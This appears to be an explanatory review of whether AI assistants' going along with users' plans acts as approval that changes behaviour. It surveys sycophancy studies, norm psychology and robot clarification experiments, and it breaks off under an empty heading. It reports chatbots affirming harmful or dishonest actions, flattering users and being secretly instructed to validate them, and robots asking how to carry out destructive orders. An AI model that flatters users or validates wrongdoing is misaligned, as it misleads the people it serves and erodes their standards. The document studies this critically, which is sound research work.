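# Does an AI assistant's acquiescence act as a social endorsement that shifts what users do?

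## What does it mean for an assistant's going along to count as approval?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. People use them to look things up, draft documents, and talk through quarrels, plans and decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users by 2026. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of American adults under thirty had asked one for relationship advice.

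Often a user already has a plan or an opinion, and the assistant goes along with it. If a colleague or friend did the same, the user might well take it as approval. Whether users also take it that way from a chatbot, and whether they then act differently, is an empirical question.

Take an employee who comes back from a work trip and plans to add two taxi rides that never happened to the expense claim. The employee tells a chatbot so, explains that the company never covers tips, and asks for help with the wording. The chatbot could object. It could also reply in any of these ways, which run from the least stated approval to the most:

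| Kind of reply | What the employee reads |
|---|---|
| Help without comment | Two neatly worded taxi entries, with dates and amounts |
| Clarifying question | "Does your company want receipts for small amounts?" |
| Neutral considerations | A list: finance teams check some small claims, rules on tips vary, vague entries attract questions |
| Agreement | "That seems fair, since you were out of pocket anyway," and then the entries |
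| Praise | "Smart way to get back what they owe you," and then the entries |

All five replies are acquiescence, which from here on means any reply that lets a user's stated plan or attitude go forward without objection. They are ordered by how much approval their words state. The employee may interpret them differently. The order also doesn't reflect how much each reply helps in practice, because the draft written without comment does more for the padded claim than the question does.

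### The endorsement hypothesis

The endorsement hypothesis is that users read acquiescence as approval, that this changes what they think is acceptable, and that their conduct changes as a result. Any of these steps can fail. The employee might take the draft as approval and still think that padding a claim is theft. Or the employee might be convinced by the reply that padding is fine, but still file an honest claim for fear of the auditor.

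A change in conduct also does not by itself show that approval caused it. If the employee files the padded claim, the chatbot's apparent approval may have persuaded them. But they may already have decided and only wanted the wording, or having the wording ready may have made filing easy enough to go ahead. Each step therefore needs its own evidence, and existing experiments stop at different steps. Cheng and colleagues mainly asked people how right they felt after a quarrel and whether they meant to make amends, while Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, many of them for real money.

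The middle step, the change in what people think acceptable, involves two easily confused kinds of belief: injunctive norms, which are beliefs about what others approve or disapprove of, and descriptive norms, which are beliefs about what others do. The employee may think that colleagues disapprove of padded claims but that most of them pad anyway, so the first belief discourages padding and the second encourages it. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants to guess what fraction of other participants had chosen above a certain threshold, and paid a bonus for accurate guesses. This measures a descriptive norm, so a shift in the answers would not show whether participants had come to expect approval.

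Sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than is warranted, is a narrower idea than acquiescence. An assistant that helps word an honest expense claim acquiesces but is not sycophantic. Researchers do not agree on a standard for what is warranted, and many measures also pick up tone. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, took human comments telling people that they had behaved badly and had a model rewrite them in a more receptive style, one that acknowledges the other person's view. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored as markedly more sycophantic on four common indicators. A chatbot that kindly tells the employee that the plan is fraud would therefore score as more sycophantic on some tests than one that says so bluntly.

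### Three tools of the experiments

Experimenters usually vary how agreeable a chatbot is by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. Conlon and Schwardmann used two system prompts that were identical except that one encouraged the chatbot to help participants feel confident in the direction they were already leaning. Participants never saw this instruction. Because people are randomly assigned to a version, a difference in what they do afterwards can be attributed to the chatbot rather than to the kind of person who seeks out flattery.

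Both teams preregistered their experiments on people, meaning they filed their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis in a dated record before collecting data. Researchers who measure ten outcomes and report only the two that worked can make almost anything look like an effect. Preregistration makes this much harder to hide, though it doesn't ensure that the measures are good.

Studies also use different scales, so researchers often convert results into a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If ratings of how acceptable it is to pad a claim have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and users who read an agreeable reply average 0.3 points higher than those who did not, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average user who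 read the agreeable reply gives a higher rating than about 58% of those who did not read it. Cheng and colleagues report their main effects on people in points on a seven-point scale, while Conlon and Schwardmann report theirs in standard deviations, so the raw numbers can't be compared directly.

### How often assistants go along

The endorsement hypothesis would matter little if assistants seldom went along with anything doubtful. In the first study of their paper, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues sent 11,587 prompts to 11 models and examined only the replies. The prompts were 3,027 open questions asking for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing something harmful or dishonest. The Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000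 posts. Some of the statements resembled the employee's case. One writer was considering lying about when some documents went out, and another was considering pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

The main measure was the action endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that affirm a user's action, counting only replies that clearly affirm it or clearly do not. On the advice questions, human answers from top-rated online comments and professional columnists affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, compared with a human baseline of 0%. On the harmful statements, the models' endorsement rate was 47%.

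The headline result in *Science*, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), lists every model's rate on the advice questions. The models affirm about 87% of the time on average, 48 points above the human rate of 39%. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treats the figure as a ratio, "49 percent more likely than a human", which would put the models at only about 58%. The technology news site The Decoder reads the chart in percentage points, with models between 38 and 55 points above the human line. On the Reddit posts, the human baseline is zero, so a ratio could not be computed.

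So the 49 is in percentage points, but it is less clear which results went into it. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, which rounds to 49, but Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) ties the figure to the advice questions and the Reddit posts alone and gives the 47% separately. Separating them makes sense because the paper reports no human rate for the harmful statements, and averaging all three would treat that rate as zero. For the Reddit posts, the human baseline is zero by construction, because the researchers selected posts where the verdict went against the poster. The 51% therefore measures how often models contradict a community verdict of wrongdoing, not how much more lenient they are than a typical person. The comparison on the advice questions, 87% against 39%, is the cleanest of the three.

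Even that comparison leaves out most of the replies. An AI judge (GPT-4o) sorted them into four groups: replies that clearly did not affirm the action, replies that affirmed it explicitly, replies that affirmed it implicitly (for instance, by answering the question without addressing the action), and neutral or irrelevant replies. Two human annotators agreed on only 49% of cases when they used all four labels, but on 84% when they chose only between explicit affirmation and clear non-affirmation, so the main results drop the implicit and neutral replies. For the advice questions, this removed between 57% and 86% of each model's replies. Of the five answers to the employee, only the agreement and the praise would clearly be counted.

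When the dropped replies are added back to the preprint's counts for the advice questions, models explicitly affirmed the action in about 25% of all replies and human advisers in about 12%. Models clearly declined to affirm it in about 3%, and humans in about 19%. The gap in objections is therefore slightly larger than the gap in explicit approval. By this rough count, 97% of the models' replies contained no clear objection, compared with 81% of the humans' replies. The endorsement rate cannot show whether users hear approval in these replies.

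Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baselines in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, which the blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes. In their response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng's team conceded that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people treat the same assistant as adviser, editor and neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had chosen judges with no stake in the matter, and the results held when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit. They leave open whether the employee's close friends would be stricter or more lenient than strangers. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the AI judge also fails occasionally, and adds guidelines to its instructions to reduce these failures. None of these problems looks large enough to eliminate a gap of 48 points.

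### Newer models

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. These are old by the standards of late 2026, but Conlon and Schwardmann ran a more recent check. They took 30 decision problems from economics, such as how much of a sum to share with a stranger or how much to invest in a risky fund, and wrote two opening messages for each, leaning in opposite directions. They sent all 60 messages to 102 further models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading consumer products as of September 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and the GPT-5.6 family. Another AI model then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply.

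All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments, and all of them, on average, agreed with users and flattered them. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024 (the share of supporting arguments fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year).

This measure differs from the endorsement rate, since a model can list five reasons for a plan without calling the plan acceptable, so the result does not show that the 87% still holds. One advantage of the measure is that it needs no human baseline. The model receives each problem from two users with opposite leanings. If one side has better arguments, an even-handed model will look too supportive of one user and too critical of the other. These two effects should roughly cancel, but they did not for any model.

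Both teams reached the models mostly through developer access, the channel that programmers use, whereas most people use an app or a website. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, put the same Reddit-based prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek by both routes and collected 57,000 replies. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic, and in the most extreme comparison their odds of giving a sycophantic reply were more than seven times as high. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on one test, which checks whether a model tells both parties to a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. It did so in 43% of cases on the consumer site and 82% through developer access. The published rates therefore probably understate how much agreement ordinary users get from most products, though they could overstate it for any one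 product.

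## When do people take other people's silence or agreement as approval?

Assistants go along with most of what users bring to them, but the endorsement hypothesis holds only if users also take this as approval. The main reason to expect that they do comes from research with human listeners.

The focus theory of normative conduct, proposed by the social psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues, holds that a norm guides what people do when they are paying attention to it. If only one kind of norm is on a person's mind, that kind has the stronger influence. For instance, people drop more litter in a car park that is already full of it, because the litter draws attention to what others do there. They may know that most people disapprove of littering, but they aren't thinking about it.

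On this theory, a chatbot's reply could affect the employee who invented taxi rides even if it taught them nothing new. The employee already knows what the finance department thinks of padded claims, but a relaxed "that seems fair" might bring a more tolerant opinion to mind.

### A happy face on the door

In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) tested the theory on 290 households in San Marcos, California. They read the electricity meters and hung a note on each door with the household's daily use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. On half of the notes, chosen at random, they also drew a face, happy if the household had used less than average and sad if it had used more.

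| Household's use at the start | Note | Before (kWh per day) | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 |
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 |

Frugal households that were told only the average electricity use raised their own by almost 9%. Those that also got a happy face used about as much as before. The face signaled approval but gave no information about electricity. The pattern was the same after four weeks, when use had risen from 10.15 to 11.13 without the face and from 10.04 to 10.14 with it.

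Every household got a note, so some of the change in use may be ordinary drift, since people who use unusually little one week tend to use more the next. Drift should affect both groups of frugal households equally, though, so the comparison between them still holds. A bigger problem is that the researchers mainly compared each group with its own starting point, and finding a clear rise in one group but not in the other doesn't establish that the two differ. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time after one week and about 4% of the time after four. So the evidence that the face itself made the difference is decent but not overwhelming.

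The company Opower later sent similar reports to millions of homes. In a 2018 retrospective, Schultz and colleagues reported an average energy saving of 2% to 5% across more than 100 deployments, each with a randomly chosen comparison group. The reports combined the neighbourhood average with a sign of approval, so these results don't isolate the effect of approval. The reports also increased electricity use among politically conservative households that already used a lot and had shown no interest in environmental causes, presumably because they did not want to resemble the people who were saving energy.

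### When one person condones prejudice

In *Reducing the Expression of Racial Prejudice*, Blanchard, Lilly and Vaughn (1991) had participants hear others either condemn or accept racism before giving their own opinions. Those who heard condemnation expressed more strongly antiracist views than those who heard acceptance, whether one person or several had spoken and whether participants answered publicly or privately. Those who heard acceptance also expressed less strongly antiracist views than those who heard no opinion.

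Zitek and Hebl (2007), in *The role of social norm clarity in the influenced expression of prejudice*, extended this work with 270 women at an American university. An experimenter approached each woman on campus, and a second woman, secretly working with the researchers, joined them as if by chance. The second woman answered five questions about discrimination first, always taking the most condemning or the most condoning position. In a control group, she wrote her answers down, so the participant heard no opinion. On a seven-point scale of prejudice, participants averaged 2.01 after hearing condemning answers, 3.14 in the control group and 3.87 after hearing condoning answers. In an email follow-up a month later, the condemning and condoning groups still differed (2.89 against 3.42), although neither clearly differed from the control group.

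The effect depended heavily on the subject. When someone condoned discrimination against ex-convicts, an issue on which participants saw no clear correct answer, the average rose from 3.96 to 5.29. Participants did see a clear correct answer on discrimination against Black people, and there the average rose only from 2.46 to 2.72, which could have been chance. Zitek and Hebl also describe a 1996 replication by Monteith and colleagues on attitudes to Black people and gay men, in which hearing someone condemn discrimination influenced people but hearing someone condone it did not. One person's approval seems to matter most when people are unsure what everyone else thinks.

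These experiments are an imperfect model of a chatbot because the other person speaks first, whereas an employee using a chatbot announces the plan and then waits for a reaction. Research on confronting prejudice follows the same order as the chatbot case: the participant says or does something biased and then either hears an objection or doesn't. *Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (Wood, Persson and colleagues, 2025) pooled 91 results of this kind. People who heard an objection showed 0.54 standard deviations less bias afterwards. The effect was medium to large on stereotyping and small to medium on behaviour and intentions, but there was no significant effect on the prejudiced beliefs people reported. Most of the studies took place in artificial settings and measured bias immediately.

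This comparison cannot show whether silence encouraged people or the objection discouraged them. It is also unclear whether social norms explain the effect. Wood and colleagues found that objections that appealed to social norms worked no better than other objections, and they found more support for guilt and brooding over the incident as explanations.

Li, Noland and Monteith (2024), in *Following Prejudiced Behavior, Confrontation Restores Local Anti-Bias Social Norms*, measured the norms directly, though among onlookers. Participants listened to a recording of coworkers talking in a break room. One version contained no biased remark, one had a remark followed by silence, and others had a remark that a coworker challenged (Dolan, 2024, *Confronting workplace prejudice can reset social norms*). When a coworker objected to a remark about Mexican people, listeners believed the workplace disapproved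 of bias about as much as if nobody had made the remark. When nobody objected, they believed it disapproved less. This fits the endorsement hypothesis, but the remark itself may have lowered their estimate of the workplace's disapproval, and silence may merely have failed to restore it. The result was also less consistent for remarks about Black people. According to Wood and colleagues, only Black participants showed it in that case.

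### Perceived norms can move without opinions

People can also change their view of what others accept without changing their own opinions. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, followed 1,063 people through five surveys around the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. After the ruling, participants perceived greater support for gay marriage among other Americans, but their own opinions did not shift. A separate dataset showed the same pattern. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, the researchers add that it held for both liberals and conservatives, and suggest that people may have seen the court as a trustworthy institution that understood where public opinion was heading.

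In an experiment in the same paper, however, Tankard and Paluck found that presenting a favourable ruling as likely raised both perceived norms and personal support. More than 1,600 people read an article about the case before the ruling, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Opinions may also follow over a longer period. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study in which anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had passed their own marriage laws. So the panel shows that perceived norms can change over a few months while opinions stay the same, but not that this always happens.

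People are also poor judges of how much norms affect them. Nolan, Schultz and colleagues surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy (*Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, 2008). Respondents' beliefs about what others did predicted their own behaviour better than the other beliefs in the survey, yet they rated others' behaviour as the least important reason for their choices. If the employee insists that the chatbot's opinion made no difference, that is only weak evidence that it didn't.

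### How silence can count as an answer

Linguists use an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice to explain how a listener can convey acceptance without stating it. Grice argued that people in conversation assume that each speaker is cooperating, which includes giving as much relevant information as the exchange requires. A serious problem with a plan is relevant information, so if a cooperative listener doesn't mention one, the speaker can infer that the listener sees none.

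Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer proposed that a speaker may infer acceptance if the listener moves on to a new topic. Walker (1996), in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, adds two requirements. Both people must recognise that the turn right after a proposal is the listener's first chance to react to it. Both must also follow a rule that anyone who notices a disagreement shows it as soon as possible, as people seem to do when solving a problem together. The inference is only a default, so later evidence can cancel it.

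Walker's examples came mostly from a radio programme on which callers asked for financial advice, a setting fairly close to a chatbot conversation. People in these conversations often repeated part of what they had just heard. A repetition that ended on a sharply rising tone was a query, and one that ended on a middle or low tone always signalled acceptance. Typed replies lack this cue. A listener can also reject a claim without contradicting it. If one person says there is a man in the garage and the other answers that there is *something* in the garage, the weaker wording implies doubt that it is a man. A chatbot that offers to write up "the rides you have receipts for" does something similar, and the employee might miss it.

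Philosophers disagree about what a speaker is entitled to conclude from silence. Philip Pettit argued that silence can express approval only where people are free to object. In *Conversational Pressure* (2020), Sanford Goldberg argues more broadly that speakers may presume a silent listener does not reject what they said, unless something else explains the silence. Ishani Maitra and Rae Langton, who write about hate speech, focus more on the effects of silence. They argue that bystanders who let an abusive remark pass can give the speaker a kind of informal authority without intending to.

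In *Bystanders' collective responses set the norm against hate speech*, Zapata, Sulik and colleagues (2024) tested whether people see silent bystanders as adding to the harm. They showed 329 British participants cartoons of a racist attack and asked how harmful each incident was, from 0 to 6. With a single bystander, ratings showed no detectable difference between objection and silence. With three, the median rating was 6 when all kept quiet and 5 when two objected. In a second experiment with 269 people, unanimous objection lowered the rating, but objection by a majority had no reliable effect.

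This result is some evidence against the endorsement hypothesis, since a chatbot is usually the only listener. It also contrasts with Blanchard and colleagues' finding that one person's stated opinion was enough. Perhaps people are influenced by one person's stated opinion but not by one person's silence. But the attacks were so blatant that the median rating with one silent bystander was already at the top of the scale, which left little room for silence to raise it. The participants were also judging harm as onlookers, and the attacker might have interpreted the silence differently.

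### When the inference fails

Silence is weak evidence of approval when objecting is risky. A junior employee who says nothing about the boss's expense claim may be appalled by it. The University of Bath's *Bystander support is crucial for tackling anti-social behaviour* notes that people also stay quiet or change the subject to avoid awkwardness, and that others can misread this. The research behind it, *The sound of silence* (Tirion, Mulder and colleagues, 2024), looked at how bystanders responded after someone had confronted a rule breaker. Across three experiments, participants thought the rule was stronger when bystanders backed the objector than when they did not respond, but participants' own intentions to follow the rule were only sometimes higher. Silence after an objection can therefore weaken the objection, even if the silent people agree with it.

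The inference also fails if the listener hasn't noticed a problem, because Walker's rule covers only disagreements that the listener detects. Someone who has never seen the company's expense policy can't be expected to flag a breach of it. The inference fails too if the listener has no standing to judge. A clerk who photocopies the padded claim without comment isn't approving it, because checking claims isn't the clerk's job, but an accountant's silence about the same claim could signal approval. Whether a machine has any standing to approve is a separate question.

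Even when the listener's approval is clear, a social response to a plan could make the person less likely to carry it out. *When Intentions Go Public* (2009), by Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues, reports four experiments on people working towards an identity, such as law students who intended to read law journals regularly. Those whose intentions another person had noticed put less effort into them than those whose intentions had gone unnoticed, but only if they were strongly committed to the identity. The paper's explanation is that recognition gives people a premature sense of being what they want to become. The effect should therefore matter more for someone who announces a plan to write a novel than for the employee, whose plan takes little effort and isn't tied to an identity.

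### If the listener were an assistant

Each result leads to a different expectation about users.

| Human evidence | What one would expect with an assistant |
|---|---|
| Schultz and colleagues | Praise keeps users doing what they already do. An employee who has padded claims before and is having doubts carries on, but does not pad more. |
| Zitek and Hebl | Agreement has most effect where users are unsure what others think, and little on plans that almost everyone condemns. |
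| Wood and colleagues | Users who meet no objection behave worse afterwards than users who meet one, while the beliefs they report hardly differ. |
| Tankard and Paluck | Users come to think that other people accept the plan, even if their own opinion stays the same. This should depend on whether they trust the assistant as a guide to public opinion. |
| Walker | Help without comment counts as acceptance if users expect the assistant to point out problems. A clarifying question delays the inference, a case that researchers have tested with robots. |
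| Zapata and colleagues | One assistant's silence changes little, but agreement among several might matter. |
| Gollwitzer and colleagues | Users who announce a personal goal and get a warm response work less hard at it. |

Some of these expectations conflict. If Walker's account carries over to chatbots, the two neatly worded taxi entries are enough to suggest acceptance, but the cartoon experiments cast doubt on whether a lone listener's silence has much effect. Praise should sustain a habit if it works like the happy face, but weaken a resolution if it works like the recognition that the law students received. An experiment that compares only an agreeable chatbot with a critical one could not show which of them caused the difference, the same gap as in the research on confronting prejudice. Separating their effects requires a third group of users who state the same plan and get no reaction.

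## Do people hear approval in replies that never state it?

Only two of the five possible replies to the employee with the invented taxi rides state approval: the agreement and the praise. The help without comment, the clarifying question and the neutral list contain no judgement of the plan. If people hear approval in these too, an assistant can endorse a plan without flattering anyone. The most direct evidence comes from robot experiments that tested the clarifying question.

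### A robot asks which computer to knock over

In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams, roboticists at the Colorado School of Mines, describe a problem with how robots handle ambiguous commands. If someone asks for "the cup" and there are two cups, the robot asks which one. The software produces this question as soon as it detects the ambiguity, before it checks whether the robot should obey the command at all. A robot that would never hit anyone might therefore answer an order to punch Sean by asking which Sean. Jackson and Williams use Grice's reasoning to argue that a listener will infer the robot is willing, because the answer matters only if it might throw the punch.

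*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) tested whether people draw this inference. The researchers recruited Americans online and analysed answers from 58 of them. Participants read that robots should behave ethically and not deliberately damage property. They then watched a clip in which a person asks Pepper, a humanoid robot, whether a colleague's experiment is still running. Pepper points to a computer and replies that it has been running all night, which showed participants that the computers mattered.

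Participants next rated, on a scale from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), whether the robot would think it permissible to knock over one of the computers and whether they themselves thought it would be permissible for the robot to do so.

Participants then watched a second clip. A randomly chosen half saw the person ask Pepper to knock over the computer, and Pepper asked whether to knock over the one on the left or the one on the right. The other half saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". Everyone then answered the two questions again. The "inspect" group was a control for how much ratings change when people answer twice and hear a robot ask a question.

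Before the second clip, participants thought knocking over a computer was wrong, averaging around 2 on the question about their own view. Afterwards, ratings on both questions rose by about one standard deviation more in the "knock over" group than in the "inspect" group. If the changes follow a bell curve, the average person in the "knock over" group raised their ratings more than about 85% of the "inspect" group did. With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

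Jackson and Williams report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none. They found a Bayes factor of 331 for an effect on the robot's supposed view and 310 for an effect on the participants' own. By convention, anything above 100 counts as decisive. Someone who had put the odds at 10 to 1 against an effect on the robot's supposed view should now put them at about 33 to 1 in favour. A Bayes factor of 331 makes it very likely that the two groups differed, but it doesn't identify the cause.

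### The earlier studies on paper

Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, had already found the same pattern with a written scenario. They asked 47 people to imagine a robot with basic ethical training standing in front of two important computers. Participants then imagined telling it to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask which one.

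| Question (1 to 7) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible for the robot to destroy a computer? | 2.38 | 3.83 |
| Would the robot think it permissible? | 3.13 | 4.62 |
| Would the robot comply? | 4.15 | 5.17 |

On the first question, the average participant went from fairly sure that the act was wrong to nearly neutral (the midpoint of the scale is 4), which is still far from approval. The answers also became more spread out, so some people probably changed their minds a lot while others hardly did.

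This first study had no control group. Jackson and Williams (2018) added one in *Robot*. They again used "inspect" as the harmless command and found the same two effects with 60 people.

In both written studies, participants imagined giving the order themselves, which is closer to what a chatbot user does than watching someone else give it. Jackson and Williams compared people who read the destructive exchange in the second written study with people who watched it on video. The data favoured no difference between the two groups by about three to one. Onlookers may therefore draw much the same conclusion as the person giving the order.

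These results don't fit well with Walker's account of human conversation, which implies that a clarifying question should only postpone the moment at which a speaker infers acceptance. Here, people seem to have inferred acceptance from the question itself. The wording probably matters. "Left or right?" presupposes that a computer is going to fall. "Does your company want receipts for small amounts?" is similar, because the answer is useful only if the employee files the claim. "Did you actually take these taxis?" would call the plan itself into question, and there's no reason to think it would have the same effect.

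A question of this kind may also convey more than silence does. In the cartoon experiments by Zapata and colleagues, a single bystander's silence did not detectably change how harmful people judged an attack to be.

### The question or the command?

In the video experiment, the "knock over" group heard a person give an alarming order as well as the robot's alarming question about it. Jackson and Williams point out that the order alone could have raised the ratings. Someone who works in a laboratory presumably knows which equipment is valuable, so a calm request to knock over a computer might suggest that the computer is scrap. Encountering the idea again might also have made it seem less outrageous.

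A later experiment kept the command the same. Jackson and Williams (2022) showed 80 people a video of someone who arrives first at the office, decides that working alone deserves a bonus, and tells the robot Pepper to steal the cash box. In one version, Pepper asks whether the person means the green box or the red one. In the other, which tested a redesigned reply, Pepper says it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the question rated the theft as more permissible for the robot than people who saw the refusal did (a Bayes factor of 19). They were also much more inclined to think the robot would consider the theft permissible (a Bayes factor of 12,924), which is to be expected because the other group had just heard the robot call stealing forbidden.

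The robot's reply makes a difference even when the order doesn't change. It is unclear whether the question made theft seem more acceptable or the refusal made it seem less so, so Jackson and Williams conclude only that the redesigned reply reinforced the norm against stealing or at least avoided weakening it. The video also stopped at the question. A robot that asked "green or red?" and then refused might have undone some of the damage, but they doubt it would undo all of it, because refusing to take one box doesn't rule out taking the other.

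| Experiment | People | Comparison | Bayes factor, robot's view | Bayes factor, own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, 2018 | 47 | Before and after only | 1,319 | 1,069 |
| Written, 2018 | 60 | "Destroy" or "inspect" | 9,398 | 107 |
| Video, 2019 | 58 | "Knock over" or "inspect" | 331 | 310 |
| Video, 2022 | 80 | Question or refusal | 12,924 | 19 |

None of the four experiments includes a group that hears the bad order but no reply from the robot. That group would show how much of the shift comes from the order alone.

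These experiments also measured something different from what the endorsement hypothesis claims. Participants rated what the *robot* may do. For the employee, the equivalent would be whether the chatbot may draft two false taxi entries, and someone could accept that while still thinking it wrong to submit them. Participants also had no chance to damage or steal anything themselves. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that they had only survey answers, and that the finding would be much more worrying if it extended to behaviour.

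Even the change in participants' own ratings has several possible explanations. Jackson and Williams suggest that people may have inferred that damaging important equipment is permissible, that the robot did not consider these computers important, or that its maker had a good reason to let it knock things over. Only the first is a weaker moral norm, since a person who concludes that the computers are unimportant still believes that destroying valuable equipment is wrong.

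The evidence is strongest for the first step of the hypothesis. In four small experiments from one laboratory, people who heard a robot ask how to carry out a bad order thought it more willing to obey. The question's effect on people's own standards is less certain.

### Voice assistants and insults

In the same year as the "knock over" experiment, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, made a similar argument about products people already had at home. Its report, *I'd Blush If I Could*, is named after a reply that Apple's assistant Siri once gave to a sexist insult. Amazon's Alexa answered the same kind of insult by thanking the user for the feedback, according to CBS News. The World Economic Forum's *Hey Siri, you're sexist, finds UN report on gendered technology* (2019) summarises UNESCO's claim that such servile assistants reinforce gender bias and normalise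 sexist harassment. Neowin's *UN body raises concerns over digital assistants defaulting to female voices* lists the related concern that the assistants model acceptance of harassment and verbal abuse.

This is the endorsement hypothesis on a larger scale, since the worry is about how users will treat women and not just Siri. But Siri is the target of the insult, whereas the employee's chatbot is a third party hearing about a plan. A user could read a target's meek answer as submission, or as a joke by the programmers, without taking it as permission.

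The replies UNESCO collected show how the assistants behaved. To find out whether such replies normalise abuse, researchers would have to randomly assign users to an assistant that answers insults meekly or one that objects, then observe how those users speak to other people. Of the studies discussed here, the robot experiments come closest to such a test, but they concern property damage and theft and collected only ratings. Jackson and Williams wrote in 2019 that it was unknown whether their effect would occur with a voice assistant such as Siri.

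### Neutral replies from chatbots

There is less evidence for text chatbots, and it comes mostly from researchers' difficulties in classifying replies. In experiments on people, Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed the user's behaviour with one that condemned it. They list the lack of a neutral version as a limitation, and add that in practice "neutral" replies were often interpreted as implicitly affirming.

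The main text of the article gives no figure for "often" and doesn't specify whether the readers were users or the people who labelled replies for the study. If they were users, this would directly support the endorsement hypothesis. The finding is a reason to run the experiment with a neutral chatbot, but it is too little evidence to predict the result.

The two trained students who labelled replies for Cheng and colleagues agreed on only about half of them when using all four labels. They mostly disagreed over whether a reply was implicitly affirming or neutral. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.31 with all four labels and 0.67 without the implicit and neutral labels.

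To illustrate the problem, the preprint describes a user who states an opinion and then asks what to do. If a chatbot offers suggestions without questioning the opinion, its reply could be read as affirming the opinion or as merely answering the question. The employee's neatly worded taxi entries are ambiguous in the same way.

The labels may have been vague, in which case better instructions would reduce the disagreement. Or people may interpret the same reply differently. If so, an assistant's unspoken approval depends partly on the reader, and the same draft could reassure one employee but not another. The students were also judging other people's conversations. Someone who hopes to hear that a plan is fine may find approval more readily than they did, but only a study of users could establish that.

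These ambiguous replies are common. On the statements describing harmful or dishonest behaviour, GPT-5 clearly affirmed the action in 284 replies and clearly declined to affirm it in 218. The AI judge classed the other 5,919, or 92%, as implicitly affirming or neutral. The proportion was lower for the other models, but never below 64%. How users interpret ambiguous replies matters more for the total effect of chatbots than how they react to open praise, because they see many more ambiguous replies.

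Users may also make the opposite mistake and take approval for neutrality. Stanford University (2026) notes that the chatbots in the research rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral-sounding, academic language instead. In the live conversations about real quarrels, 7% of people who had talked to the endorsing chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had talked to the condemning one. Few people raised the subject, so this is weak evidence of what the rest thought. Still, at least some users believed they had heard an impartial opinion from a chatbot that had been instructed to take their side.

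## What do people infer when an automated aid raises no objection?

If a chatbot raises no objection to an expense claim with invented taxi rides, the employee might conclude that the claim contains no mistake, or that nobody would mind it. Research on cockpit alarms and medical software mainly addresses the first conclusion. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured what people do when a machine that should warn them of problems gives no warning.

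An early study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues examined automation bias among pilots in highly automated cockpits. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, such as shutting down a healthy engine after a false fire warning. An omission error is failing to deal with a real problem because no prompt came. The employee who doesn't open the company's expense policy because the chatbot never mentioned it risks an omission error.

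### Missed gauges and missed prescriptions

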